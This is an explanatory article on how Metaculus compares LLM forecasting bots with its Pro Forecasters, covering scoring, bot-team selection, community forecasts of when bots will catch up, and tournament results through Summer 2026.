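# Metaculus questions on when AI forecasting bots will match Pro Forecasters

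## How does Metaculus compare AI bots with Pro Forecasters?

Metaculus is a website where people assign probabilities to future events, such as whether a company will go public by March or what gasoline will cost next month. Since July 2024 it has also run tournaments for forecasting bots, programs that use a large language model to research a question and submit a probability without human help. On some of the questions, Metaculus also pays ten of its best human forecasters, called Pro Forecasters or Pros, to make forecasts. Metaculus has asked its users to predict when the bots will forecast as accurately as the Pros, and each tournament that includes Pros measures the difference again. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the Pros were still ahead in the latest of these tournaments, but by a margin that chance could easily explain. How to interpret that margin depends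 a good deal on how Metaculus measures it.

### Questions, users and Pros

Every Metaculus question has written criteria, set in advance, for what counts as each answer. When the outcome is clear, an administrator resolves a binary question as Yes or No, a numeric question as a value, and a multiple-choice question as one of the listed options. If nobody can establish what happened, the question resolves as Ambiguous. If the facts are clear but the question turns out to be flawed, the administrator annuls it. Metaculus does not score ambiguous or annulled questions.

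Metaculus combines its users' forecasts into a Community Prediction, a median of each user's latest forecast that gives more weight to recent ones. It excludes bots by default. According to Metaculus, the Community Prediction has ranked among the top ten forecasters on the site over every two-year period since 2016.

The Pros set an even higher standard. Metaculus chooses them for being accurate over several years and for explaining their reasoning clearly. In July 2026, a critic suggested that Metaculus simply picked whoever had done best the previous quarter. Metaculus replied that every Pro had forecast at least 176 questions that had since resolved, that the median Pro had forecast more than 900, and that it estimated each had ranked in the top 0.1% of forecasters on the platform. Outside the tournaments, the Pros forecast for clients, including the US Centers for Disease Control and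 Prevention.

### One tournament, step by step

The series began as the AI Forecasting Benchmark, with four quarterly tournaments, and now has three seasons a year. On 12 February 2026, Metaculus renamed the whole project FutureEval. FutureEval also includes a running leaderboard of AI models with its own scoring scale, but the comparison with the Pros described here comes from the tournaments.

The Spring 2026 tournament is a good example because *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes its full design. It ran from 7 January to 15 April and drew 173 bots. Outside developers built 111 of them and competed for $50,000, while Metaculus ran the rest. The bots faced 327 questions, of which 297 eventually counted. Each week's questions opened one at a time, every two hours around the clock, and each closed after an hour and a half. Only the forecast in place when a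 question closed counted.

Metaculus also gave the ten Pros 100 of these questions, drawn at random from each week's list with some constraints to space out the schedule. In late 2024, it had deliberately given the Pros slightly harder and more uncertain questions. One of the 100 proved too ambiguous to score. Of the other 99, 63 were binary, 27 numeric and 9 multiple-choice. Typical questions that season were whether Anthropic would be a designated supply chain risk on 1 May, what the average US gasoline price would be in April, and where March 2026 would rank in the global temperature record.

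The Pros had three days to forecast each question. They worked in a private tournament that the bots couldn't read, where they could see one another's forecasts and argue in the comments. The bots forecast during the last hour and a half of those three days, and the Pros couldn't see their forecasts. The two groups therefore answered each question at nearly the same time, but the bots could use news that broke after a Pro had last looked. The Pros could correct one another, so one who had misread a question had nine colleagues to point it out.

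Developers may improve their bots mid-season, and many do, but the rules forbid a human in the loop. When Metaculus launched the first tournament, it barred developers from previewing a bot's forecast on an open question and then adjusting the bot, and it required every bot to post its reasoning with its forecast. The first tournament also differed from later ones in that its questions stayed open for 24 hours and were all binary, so a question about economic growth became one about whether growth would exceed 2%. Metaculus added numeric and multiple-choice questions in early 2025 and found that the Pros' lead was generally larger on these, which complicates comparisons between early and later seasons.

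### Why live questions

Metaculus tests bots on questions whose outcomes nobody yet knows. Many studies have instead used questions that have already resolved, which is much quicker, but a model may have the answer in its training data, in which case the test measures memory. Metaculus introduced its design in response to a 2024 dispute, when the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, announced a "superhuman" forecasting bot and other researchers disputed its method. Because every season brings new questions, developers also cannot tune a model to a fixed test. As late as May 2026, Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) noted that outside claims of parity with the best humans all rested on resolved questions.

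On live questions, a bot could score very well without any reasoning by copying the Community Prediction or the price on a betting market. Metaculus therefore closes the bots' questions before it reveals the Community Prediction, and it prefers questions that do not appear on other sites. The original rules let bots consult public forecasts, as a human might, so much of the protection against copying comes from the choice of questions.

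### Choosing the bot team

With 173 bots competing, a few could beat the Pros over a hundred questions by luck alone. Metaculus compared this to flipping a hundred fair coins five times each, where about three will land heads every time. To avoid mistaking luck for skill, it makes one main comparison, between a team of bots and a team of Pros, and it chooses the bots by their results on questions that the Pros did not answer.

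That left 227 questions in Spring 2026. Metaculus ranked the bots on these questions by the sum of their spot peer scores. A peer score compares a forecaster's log score (the logarithm of the probability given to what happened) with the log scores of all other entrants, so zero is average and forecasters aren't penalised for answering hard questions. "Spot" means the scores are compared at a single moment, here when the question closes. Metaculus uses the sum rather than the average because a bot that answers only fifty questions can get a high average by luck. The ten bots with the highest sums form the bot team.

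Some questions count for less than others in this ranking because their answers are related. If a tournament asks whether a figure will exceed 0, 1 and 2, the three outcomes provide less information than three unrelated ones would. In 2024, Metaculus proposed giving each question in a group of N logically related questions a weight of log₂(N + 1)/(N + 1). Three such questions would have a weight of 0.5 each, or 1.5 together. In Spring 2026, all the Pro questions had a weight of 1.

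The procedure selects bots by their performance on a set of questions, and the choice of questions makes some difference to which bots make the team. Two members of the Spring 2026 bot team, laertes and nostreambot, ranked outside the top ten on the full set of questions. The selection also involves a little hindsight, because the Pros were chosen before the season began, whereas nobody could have named those ten bots in January.

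The rule in 2024 was more elaborate. Metaculus took the ten best bots on the bot-only questions, computed the median forecast of the best one, the best two and so on up to ten, and chose the team size that had scored best on those same questions. *Can AI Outpredict Humans?* (Liptay, 2024) reports that this produced a team of nine in the third quarter of 2024, but Metaculus later found a calculation error and said that the best team had been all ten. In the fourth quarter, Metaculus compared the Pros with a single bot, pgodzinai, because it had scored 29.0 alone, 28.4 when paired with the runner-up and 26.3 in a group of ten. Since early 2025, Metaculus has used the simpler rule, with a team of ten.

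### Combining ten forecasts into one

Metaculus combines forecasts in the same way for the bot team and the Pro team. For a binary question, it takes the median, which one extreme forecast among ten barely affects. For a multiple-choice question, it takes the median for each option and rescales the medians to sum to 100%. For a numeric question, each forecaster submits a probability distribution, and the team's forecast is the average of the ten distributions. If a member misses a question, the team's forecast uses only the other members' forecasts.

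Numeric questions have caused some problems because bots submit their distributions as data, while humans set theirs with sliders. Some developers noticed that certain quantities, such as the number of aircraft Airbus delivers in a month, can only be whole numbers, and had their bots put all the probability in spikes on those numbers. This raised the bots' scores without improving their forecasting. When Metaculus finds such a case, it converts the question to a format that allows only the possible values.

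### The head-to-head score

For each question, the head-to-head score compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened:

head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ Pro team's probability)

The formula uses each team's forecast if the question resolves Yes, and 100% minus that forecast, which is the probability the team gave to No, if it resolves No. A positive score means the bots did better, and a negative score means the Pros did.

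Two questions from a list of striking wins and losses in Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI* show how the scoring works. The first was whether China's youth unemployment rate would be above 18.0% for August 2024. The rate had jumped in July. The Pros expected the usual seasonal decline and gave 6%, while the bots allowed for the spike lasting and gave 62%. The question resolved Yes, so the bots scored 100 × ln(62/6), or about +234. The second was whether Elon Musk would attend the Super Bowl in 2025. The Pros gave 78% because Musk had attended in the two previous years and was associated with Donald Trump. The bots found no report of any plan to attend and gave 20%. Musk did not attend. The bots had given No an 80% chance and the Pros 22%, so the bots scored 100 × ln(80/22), or about +129.

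Scores of this size come from single questions, and better reasoning does not always earn the higher score. At the end of 2024 the Pros gave a 72% chance that Nvidia would be the most valuable company in the world, knowing that it was worth about $3.6 trillion. The bot pgodzinai put the company's value at $1.2 trillion and gave a 3% chance. Nvidia was not the most valuable, so the bot gained 124 points despite getting the company's value wrong. In the same tournament it lost 197 points on whether Miami's coldest temperature in December would stay at or above Anchorage's warmest. In a tournament of a hundred questions, a single result like the Chinese one moves the average by more than two points.

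The averages themselves are much smaller. Undoing the logarithm turns an average into a ratio of probabilities. On yes/no questions, an average of −20, about the bots' worst, means that they typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the Pros did, since e^(−0.20) is 0.82. If the Pros said 50%, that would be 41%. The Spring 2026 average of −1.25 means a probability about 1% lower, or 49.4% against 50%. Liptay illustrated the scale with a perfect forecaster who says 50% on a series of questions where 50% is exactly right, and a second forecaster who says either 28% or 72% at random. The second forecaster will average about −11.

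### Simple bots and scaffolded ones

The entrants range from simple programs to elaborate ones. Among the simplest are the Metac Bots, which Metaculus runs to compare language models. More than sixty took part in Spring 2026. A typical Metac Bot searches the news, puts the results into a prompt of about thirty lines, runs the prompt five times and submits a combination of the five answers. In the prompt for binary questions, Metaculus asks the model to write down how much time is left, what would happen if nothing changed, one scenario that leads to No and one that leads to Yes. It then notes that good forecasters lean towards the status quo and asks for a probability. The prompt has stayed much the same since 2024, so differences between these bots come mostly from their models.

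Other developers build a scaffold, which is code around a model that makes it search, reason in steps and combine several forecasts. Metaculus reports that GreeneiBot2, which won the Spring 2026 bot tournament, works as follows, according to its maker. It runs several research services in parallel, takes screenshots of the web pages that will be used to settle a question, calls models from more than one supplier, checks the forecasts against the site's rules and aggregates the results of repeated runs. A scaffold can also be quick to build. Phil Godzin, the software engineer behind pgodzinai, spent under forty hours on a bot that ran two models a total of eight times, dropped the two most extreme answers and averaged the other six.

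Early results suggested that more scaffolding than the Metac Bots used added little. A Metac Bot won the bot tournament in the first quarter of 2025, and another came second in the next quarter. In Spring 2026, for the first time, none reached the top ten, and the best finished 18th. Metaculus' *FutureEval Forecasting Bot-Maker Survey*, which drew on answers from 39 developers in the Fall 2025 tournament, had already found that scaffolding makes a much larger difference once everybody is using frontier models. Metaculus estimates that, with a strong model, a good scaffold is worth about nine months of progress in the underlying models.

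## What has Metaculus asked about bots catching up, and what did forecasters expect?

Metaculus users began forecasting the bots' progress almost as soon as the first tournament opened. They gave a 19% chance that a single bot would beat the Pros' combined forecast within a year, and a 98% chance that at least one AI system would beat a team of human professionals before 2030. These forecasts are compatible because the questions set very different tests.

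### One bot against ten Pros

The question most closely tied to the tournaments is Metaculus' *Will the winning bot in any Quarterly AI Benchmarking tournament…* (2024), which opened on 20 July 2024. It would resolve Yes if a winning bot beat the Pros' combined forecast before the third quarter of 2025. Metaculus had just announced four quarterly tournaments, each with $30,000 in prizes, in *Launching the AI Forecasting Benchmark Series Q3*, so the bots had at most four chances.

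This was a harder test for bots than the comparison Metaculus now makes between a team of ten bots and a team of ten Pros. Combining forecasts from several forecasters cancels out some of their errors, and here only the Pros had that advantage, though many bots average several runs of a model. The official comparison for the fourth quarter of 2024 came close to this test. It compared a single bot, pgodzinai, with the Pros, and the Pros won. Metaculus also compared the Pros' median forecast with each of the 32 bots that had answered more than half of the questions. The Pros were more accurate than all 32, and the difference was statistically significant for 29 of them.

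In December 2024, with 32 forecasters, the Community Prediction was 23%, and the middle half of the forecasts ranged from 17% to 35%. By June 2025, with 38 forecasters, the prediction was 19% and the range was 5% to 30%. The prediction was still 19% when the question closed on 30 June with 42 forecasters.

That closing figure looks high. By then Metaculus had published three comparisons, all won by the Pros, and only one tournament was left. The third comparison had appeared nine days earlier under the heading "Pro Forecasters Crush Bots". A Community Prediction can include forecasts that are months old, and perhaps many users never updated theirs. The median hardly moved, but the lower end of the range fell from 17% to 5%, which suggests that some users had become much more sceptical.

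The question resolved No on 20 July 2025, before Metaculus announced the second quarter's winning bots on 14 August and published their comparison with the Pros on 26 October. The wording "before Q3 of 2025" may explain the timing. If a bot's win had to be known before 1 July, the second-quarter tournament could not count, and the three published comparisons were enough to settle the question. If the win only had to come in a tournament that ended before 1 July, the question resolved three months too early. The answer is No either way, because the Pros were clearly ahead in the second quarter too. But users who read the deadline the first way were giving the bots three chances instead of four.

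One outcome also can't show whether 19% was a good forecast. An event with a true chance of 19% fails to happen about four times in five, and a No would also have been unsurprising if the crowd had said 5%.

### Any win before 2030

The Metaculus question *Will any AI system beat a team of human pros…* has a much later deadline, the start of 2030, and is not limited to the quarterly series. The forecast was about 90% in mid-2025 and 95% that autumn. It was 98% in June 2026, with 174 forecasters, and still 98% in July, with 207.

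The forecast rose while the Pros were winning every tournament. The reasons listed beside the question help explain why: bots performed strongly in a recent Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to humans and bots; more tournaments give AI more chances; and a single victory is enough.

The question's title is ambiguous in ways that could affect the date of a Yes resolution, if not its likelihood. An "AI system" might be one bot or the combined forecast of ten. "Beat" might mean any lead or only a statistically significant one. A team of "human pros" might be the Metaculus Pros or some other group. With more than three years left and several tournaments a year, users could be almost certain of a Yes without agreeing on what these terms mean. The question was still open in July 2026.

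A median of 98% among 207 people is good evidence of broad agreement on the site. It doesn't show when they expected the win, since someone who expected it in 2026 and someone who expected it in 2029 could both have said 98%.

### Questions about a date

Metaculus (2021) opened the oldest of the catch-up questions, *When will an AI program be better than humans at making Metaculus forecasts?*, on 24 April 2021, more than three years before the first bot tournament. Its closing date is the end of 2299. In March 2025 it had 172 forecasters and a median forecast of 2031. The middle half of the combined forecast ran from 2026 to 2043, and 2% of the probability was beyond 2299.

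By June 2026 the median had moved to August 2032, and Metaculus had annulled the question, so there will be no official answer and no scores. Only 13 people had joined since March 2025, so the later date may not reflect a considered response to a year of AI progress. "Better than humans" is also vague. A bot could forecast better than the typical Metaculus user long before it could beat the Community Prediction, and either could happen well before or after it beats the Pros. In June 2026, users gave a 98% chance that an AI system would beat a team of pros before 2030, a deadline more than two years earlier than the median date on this question. Forecasters on this question seem to have considered it a more demanding test, although the two groups were not the same people.

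On 11 September 2024, Metaculus (2024) opened a narrower question from one of its user-run communities, *When Will an AI be Amongst the Best Forecasters on Metaculus*. The test is whether a bot is among the top ten accounts on a Metaculus leaderboard, so the Pros need not take part. With 14 forecasters, the median was 7 July 2027, and the middle half of the forecast ran from February 2026 to January 2029. In July 2025, with 17 forecasters, the median was 11 February 2028. By that autumn it was 23 January 2028, still with 17 forecasters.

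The median shifted by seven months as three people joined the group. Some of the original 14 may have changed their minds, but in a group this small, a few newcomers with late dates can move the median that far without any news about AI. The spread is more informative than the median. Half the probability lay within about three years, so the group expected bots to reach the top ten in years rather than decades, but its forecasts were too spread out to support a claim that this would happen in a particular season.

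### Forecasting a single tournament

Other questions resolved within weeks. The best known was whether a Metaculus bot would finish in the top 100 of the Quarterly Cup (now the Metaculus Cup) for the first quarter of 2025. Metaculus had entered two of its simple bots, metac-GPT4o and metac-o1, which ran on the OpenAI models in their names. Both the Pros and the competing bots had to forecast this question.

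At the time, the two bots ranked 277th and 299th. A Pro named Zaldath noted this and wrote, "I think they'll continue to be there." The Pros put the chance of a top-100 ranking at 0.7%, while the bots put it at 81%. One of the bots, metac-exa, found no record of past rankings and relied on the general trend in AI.

A Metaculus bot did reach the top 100. Under the head-to-head formula, the bots gained 100 × ln(81/0.7), or about 475 points, roughly twice what they gained on Chinese youth unemployment. Metaculus concluded that the Pros had relied too much on the early standings, whereas the bots had missed those standings and were optimistic about AI progress. The bots therefore did well partly because they lacked information, and they might well have given a much lower figure if they had found the same rankings as Zaldath. Still, the Pros' 0.7% was an extreme forecast to base on mid-contest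 rankings that later questions could change.

Ordinary users were less confident than the Pros that the bots would stay where they were. In *What will the highest rank of metac-GPT4o or metac-o1 be…*, Metaculus user skmmcj (2025) asked how high the better of the two bots would finish. The question opened on 17 February and drew 61 forecasters, whose final median was 121st place. That median implies they gave the bots slightly less than an even chance of reaching the top 100. However, they could update their forecasts until 20 March and may have seen better standings than the Pros had. The question resolved at 34th place on 8 April. In Metaculus' *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results*, published in June, metac-o1 ranked 25th of 617.

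The crowd underestimated the bots again that summer. On 23 June, Metaculus opened *What will be the ratio of the highest performing bot…* (2025), on which 33 forecasters predicted the best bot's score in the Summer 2025 Metaculus Cup as a percentage of the top five participants' score. TIME reported in September that participants had expected about 40%, but that a bot from the start-up Mantic had scored over 80%. When users then forecast Mantic's place in the autumn cup, their median forecast was ninth.

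A 2026 version of the question concerns the Astral Codex Ten blog's annual forecasting contest. Manifold's *[ACX 2026] What percent of the top 5 human average score…*, a market that follows the Metaculus resolution, is based on the best bot's peer score divided by the mean peer score of the top five humans. A result above 100% means the bot did better. Traders gave that a 28% chance, and they considered 90% to 100% the most likely range, at 29%.

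These questions are easier to interpret than the open-ended ones because they resolve soon, to a number. But two underestimates in 2025 are too few to show a pattern, and the top-100 question is famous because it appears on Metaculus' list of the most lopsided results between bots and Pros. A high finish in the cups also doesn't show that a bot matches the Pros, since it can rank high among hundreds of volunteers and still lose to the combined forecast of ten Pros.

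### Nate Silver and Tyler Cowen

On his podcast in July 2024, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Nate Silver, the statistician who founded the election-forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, when an AI would be as good as a superforecaster. Superforecasters are the people who did best in the psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting studies. Cowen guessed three or four years, or perhaps only two. In Conversations with Tyler's *Nate Silver on Risk-takers, Politicians, and Poker Players (Ep. 219)*, Silver answered "15 or 20" years. He thought prediction was a hard skill in which life experience probably helped, and that AI would struggle most with loosely structured problems.

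Cowen and Silver returned to the subject a year later, in Conversations with Tyler's *Nate Silver on Life's Mixed Strategies (Ep. 251)* (2025). Cowen recalled Silver's forecast as "at least 10 to 15 years", and Silver said this was still about right. The 10 to 15 years that people usually attribute to Silver therefore began with Cowen misremembering the original forecast as five years shorter. Cowen also remembered giving two to three years in 2024, and now said one to two.

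Cowen and Silver now gave more specific reasons. Cowen pointed to AI's gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad and suggested that if five superforecasters wrote a five-page prompt for GPT-5, which was about to come out, "we'd be there already". Cowen saw superforecasters as disciplined people with good methods that a model could copy. Silver replied that the world keeps changing, unlike a mathematics problem, and noted that language models were very bad at poker, where players must adapt quickly to their opponents. Silver also doubted that a model could learn good judgement by imitation, and remarked that a "B+ trader" often ends up on the losing side of a trade.

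The two were arguing about an easier standard than the one in the tournaments. Cowen's original question was about matching one superforecaster, while the tournaments require bots to match the combined forecast of ten people.

In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute supported Cowen's view with results from its benchmark, ForecastBench. The benchmark compares models with superforecasters by Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. The best models had been improving by about 0.016 a year, and a linear trend had them matching superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from December 2025 to January 2028. *From the Forecasting Research Institute*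 (2025), a post on Cowen's blog Marginal Revolution, gave Tetlock's best guess as "probably sometime in 2026".

The trend line is weaker evidence than its precise date suggests. GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters had not answered any of the same questions, so Bastani and colleagues had to compare them indirectly, through other models. They also found that GPT-4.5 had mostly copied the market forecasts in its prompts, with a correlation of 0.994. But the models had no access to news and were given only basic prompts, which probably held them back. Metaculus users expected a later date. In June 2026, their median forecast for when language models would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench was 9 February 2028, just after the end of that confidence interval, but only ten people had forecast.

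## How far behind the Pros have the bots been in each tournament?

Metaculus has published six comparisons between the bots and the Pros, and the Pros had the better average score in every one. They led by 9 to 20 points per question in the first four tournaments, but by only 1.25 points in Spring 2026 and 0.26 points in Summer 2026.

| Season | Shared questions | Bot team | Head-to-head score | 95% interval | p-value |
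|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 113 | nine bots | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 0.036 (two-sided) |
| Q4 2024 | 122 (96 after weighting) | pgodzinai alone | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 0.079 (two-sided) |
| Q1 2025 | 96 | ten bots | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 0.0014 (two-sided) |
| Q2 2025 | 93 | ten bots | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 0.00001 (one-sided) |
| Spring 2026 | 99 | ten bots | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 0.247 (one-sided) |
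| Summer 2026 | — | ten bots | −0.26 | roughly −6.5 to 6 | 0.935 (two-sided) |

The scores up to Spring 2026 come from Metaculus, and the Summer score comes from Wilson. The Summer interval is an estimate based on the score and its p-value, assuming about a hundred shared questions.

A p-value is the probability of a lead at least as large as the one observed if the two teams were equally accurate. The one-sided values include only leads by the Pros, so they are half as large as the two-sided values, which include leads by either team. The 0.247 for Spring 2026 is one-sided and would be about 0.49 if two-sided.

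The table has no row for Fall 2025 because Metaculus ran a tournament with 134 bots that season but published no comparison with the Pros. Its list of results skips from the second quarter of 2025 to Spring 2026. The bots made nearly all their measured progress in that interval, so the results can't show whether they caught up gradually or all at once.

### The first four tournaments

The Pros were clearly ahead in three of the first four tournaments. The exception was the fourth quarter of 2024, when the interval just included zero.

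In the first tournament, Liptay found that the bots overestimated how likely events were. Events they gave a 29% chance happened 12% of the time. Their forecasts were also inconsistent. For example, the chance that all cryptocurrencies together would be worth more than $1.5 trillion should equal the chance of a value between $1.5 and $2 trillion plus the chance of a value above $2 trillion. On questions like this, the bots' probabilities for the two parts added up to 24% more on average than their probability for the whole, compared with 2% for the Pros.

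A developer could correct the first of these faults by lowering the bot's forecasts, but that would not have been enough to match the Pros. In the next tournament, pgodzinai's probabilities matched how often events happened about as well as the Pros' did, but the Pros were much better at distinguishing questions that would resolve Yes from those that would resolve No. Metaculus reports that the Pros' average forecast was 44 percentage points higher on the Yes questions than on the No questions, compared with 26 points for pgodzinai. Metaculus thought the Pros were generally better at finding information.

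Metaculus announced that result under a headline about bots "closing the gap". The score had improved by 2.4 points, from −11.3 to −8.9, but each score was uncertain by about ten points either way. Readers objected that a lead without statistical significance doesn't mean the two sides are close, and one pointed out that a tournament with a single question could have produced the same finding. A co-author agreed that the headline was "a bit dramatic". The bots then did worse in each of the next two tournaments.

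The tournaments added multiple-choice and numeric questions in early 2025, which may explain part of that decline. Wilson and Bash found that the bots did far worse on multiple-choice questions than on the other types, and again a quarter later. The next table gives the bot team's score for each type, with the number of questions in brackets.

| Season | Yes/no | Multiple-choice | Numeric |
|---|---|---|---|
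| Q1 2025 | −9.8 (48) | −37.5 (24) | −8.7 (20) |
| Q2 2025 | −14.8 (55) | −32.9 (17) | −23.2 (21) |
| Spring 2026 | −2.51 (63) | −5.02 (9) | +3.47 (21) |

The bots also didn't improve on yes/no questions alone, where they scored −11.3, −8.9, −9.8 and −14.8 over the four tournaments, so the new question types don't explain their lack of progress.

The bots were probably getting better during this time. Metaculus kept entering metac-gpt-4o with few changes, and it fell from 4th of 55 to 17th of 44, then 44th of 45 and 82nd of 96. These ranks are only a rough guide, because they depend on which other bots enter and because Metaculus changed the bot's news source and made small changes to its prompt.

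If so, the Pros must have improved too, or the gap would have narrowed. Metaculus suggested that they had improved by practicing as a team. AI tools may also have sped up their research, but the Pros Metaculus asked said that learning to work together and borrowing one another's forecasting patterns had helped more. The gap may also have stayed the same, since the intervals are so wide that the bots' true score could have been about −15 in all four tournaments.

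### Spring 2026

The bots' score of −1.25 in Spring 2026 was much better than those results. Its interval lies entirely above the one for the second quarter of 2025, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole improvement, though it may explain some of it. If the bots' true score had been about −15 until Spring 2026, they were a little unlucky in the second quarter of 2025, and the real improvement was closer to 14 points than 19.

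The interval was also less than half as wide as before, although the number of questions had hardly changed. The standard deviation of the scores on individual questions, calculated from the intervals, fell from about 42 points to about 18. The bots' forecasts were therefore much closer to the Pros' on individual questions, as well as on average.

The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger. A team can win most questions and still be less accurate overall. Suppose one forecaster always gives 90% to events that happen 90% of the time, and another always gives them 95%. The second forecaster will win nine questions out of ten by about 5 points each, lose the tenth by 69, and end up an average of 2 points behind per question. The Pros made more extreme forecasts than the bots in both 2024 tournaments. If they also did so in 2026, that would help explain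 why they won more often but by smaller margins.

The bots were ahead on one type of question for the first time, scoring +3.47 on numeric questions. That figure seems to cover only the 21 questions with a continuous range of answers, excluding six with a limited set of possible values. The sample is small, and Metaculus warned against giving much weight to any of the results by type. The improvement on yes/no questions, from −14.8 to −2.51, is more reliable because there were at least 55 of them each time.

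Metaculus also ranked bots and Pros as individuals on the 99 questions. In both 2025 tournaments, all ten Pros had finished above every bot. In Spring 2026, nine of the ten Pros did, and two bots, GreeneiBot2 and Preseen-Atlas, finished just above the tenth. The leading Pro's average spot peer score was 25.3 points per question, compared with 20.5 for GreeneiBot2 and 18.6 for the lowest Pro. Each of these averages is uncertain by six points or more, so the exact order means little.

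Because the ranking uses total points, Preseen-Chestnut came 15th after answering only 71 questions, although its average of 23.2 would have been fifth.

Nearly all the Pros beat every bot, yet the two teams finished almost level, partly because the bots gained from being combined. The top bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots all scored around −2. The Pros probably gained less from being combined, because they could already read one another's forecasts and arguments before settling on their own.

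Teams of four bots had the best score, but the differences among teams of two to ten were too small to mean much. Beyond ten, scores worsened as weaker bots joined, then levelled off at around fifty.

### Summer 2026

In the results published on 1 December 2026, the Pros' lead fell to 0.26 points. On a yes/no question where the Pros gave the actual outcome 50%, that lead would mean the bots gave it about 49.9%. Wilson reports that the change since spring could also easily be due to chance (p = 0.784).

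The Summer score is closer to zero than the Spring score but less precise. A p-value of 0.935 for such a small lead implies an uncertainty of about six points either way, compared with less than four in spring. The result is therefore equally compatible with a Pro lead or a bot lead of several points. It supports the view that the spring result was not a fluke, but it adds little evidence that the bots were still gaining on the Pros.

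The individual ranking changed more. Four Pros finished above every bot, down from nine, and bots took four of the top ten places instead of one. But more bots competed, 274 compared with 173 in spring, so a few more could have finished high by luck. The best bots may still have improved, but the ranking is weaker evidence of that than the comparison between teams.

Most bots were far behind the Pros. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, slightly worse than the nine-bot team in the first tournament two years earlier. Any team of 30 or more bots did worse than the team of the top ten.

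### How comparable are the seasons?

The two 2024 tournaments are the hardest to compare with the rest because they had only yes/no questions and used a different rule for choosing the bot team. In Spring 2026 the best bot alone did about three points worse than the team of ten, so team size can make a noticeable difference.

Metaculus chose the Pros' questions by hand in the first quarter of 2025, to cover varied topics and avoid questions with related outcomes. It drew them at random in the second quarter of 2025 and in Spring 2026. Those two tournaments are the best pair for measuring the bots' improvement because they also had the same team rule and all three question types.

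Even in that pair, the mix of questions differed. Multiple-choice questions, the bots' weakest type, fell from 17 of 93 to 9 of 99. The change in the mix accounts for little more than one point of the 19-point improvement. If the bots had repeated their 2025 score on each type with the Spring 2026 mix, they would have averaged about −18.7 instead of −20.03.

The Pros had two days for each question in 2025 and three in Spring 2026. The extra day should have given them more time for research, making it harder for the bots to catch up. But a Pro who forecast on the first day and never returned could have missed another day of news. Neither effect seems likely to have changed the scores by many points.

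### Why the bots improved

Newer models are an obvious explanation, which can be tested fairly directly with the Metac Bots because they share a prompt. In Spring 2026 the best of them ran OpenAI's GPT-5.1 at a high reasoning setting and averaged 11.3 points against the other Metac Bots. The one running o3, the best model in the second quarter of 2025, averaged 8.5. With a simple bot, the best newer model scored only about three points higher than o3, and the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap.

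Developers outside Metaculus could do more with newer models because they could build better scaffolds and switch models during the season, while the Metac Bots stayed the same. The best simple Metac Bot fell to 14th in Fall 2025 and 18th in Spring 2026. Metac Bots also made up less of the bot team, with five of the ten members in the first quarter of 2025, three in the second and none in Spring 2026.

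Metac Bots have also competed in the Metaculus Cup. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that one finished 37th among the 51 entrants who forecast more than three quarters of the questions in the Summer 2025 cup. Metac Bots then came 23rd of 42 in the autumn and 33rd of 54 in Spring 2026. The model and the human competition varied, so small changes in rank mean little, but the results show no sign of a jump like the bot team's.

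These results suggest that much of the improvement came from scaffolds that made better use of newer models. They can't separate the effect of the scaffolds from that of the models, because the best outside bots had both. Metaculus also credits the combination, and dates the change to Fall 2025, when models became clearly better at using their scaffolds. The larger field may also have helped, since Metaculus was picking its top ten from 173 bots instead of 96.

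The evidence for higher reasoning settings is more direct. Metaculus ran eight models at both a standard setting and one with more reasoning before answering, and the version with more reasoning scored higher in all eight pairs. If the setting made no difference, that would happen about once in 256 trials, although the real odds are less extreme because all the bots answered the same questions. With GPT-5.1, the higher setting raised the average from 4.6 to 11.3, a bigger difference than the one between GPT-5.1 and o3. A year earlier the results were mixed, and o3 did worse at its high setting than at its normal one.

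Metaculus also surveyed bot makers about their methods after the Spring 2026 tournament and received 58 responses. The ten best-placed respondents all used GPT-5.2 or a later model in the GPT-5 series for their final forecasts, and nine used GPT-5.4. Using GPT-5.4 correlated with performance more strongly than any other feature in the survey, at 0.42, while using one of Anthropic's Opus models had almost no correlation with performance.

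These correlations are weaker evidence than the paired tests. Metaculus tested 33 features, and four had p-values below 0.05, when one or two would be expected by chance. None remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Even a reliable correlation would not isolate the model's effect, since a developer who pays for the newest model may also put more work into the rest of the bot.

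The choice of search provider seems to have mattered less. Metaculus ran eleven bots on the same model, DeepSeek-R1, with different search arrangements, and the top two scored almost the same, at 3.5 and 3.2 points. The second-placed bot, which used the news service AskNews, scored higher than a version that did no research, but their uncertainty ranges overlapped.

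## Does a gap near zero mean that the bots have matched the Pros?

Whether bots that trail by 0.26 points have matched the Pros depends on what "match" means. The bots have never won a tournament on points. In 2026 the Pros' lead was small enough to be due to chance, and the best single bots now score about as well as a typical Pro. But the bots and Pros share only about a hundred questions per tournament, so the Pros could still be three or four points better.

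### What counts as a match

The simplest test is whether the bots' average head-to-head score against the Pros is above zero. The bots have failed it all six times.

It is easier to show that a gap is too small to distinguish from chance than to show that the bots have matched the Pros. The gap was that small in both 2026 tournaments, but also in the fourth quarter of 2024, when pgodzinai lost by 8.9 points. The Pros then clearly won the next two tournaments. Metaculus warned that its spring result "should not be confused with a tie".

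Showing that the gap is small takes more evidence. The data have to rule out any gap larger than a chosen limit, which is the largest gap that would be unimportant. Metaculus named no such limit in its spring analysis, so the answer depends on the choice. A gap of 5 points is equivalent to the bots giving 47.6% to an outcome that the Pros give 50%. With that limit, the bots just pass, because the spring interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37. They fail with a limit of 3 points, and the less precise summer result fails with either limit.

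Combining the two tournaments reduces the uncertainty a little. Assuming the true gap was the same in both, the precision-weighted average is about −1.0, with a 95% interval from −4.1 to 2.1. A Pro lead of more than 5 points is therefore unlikely, but a lead of 3 points is possible.
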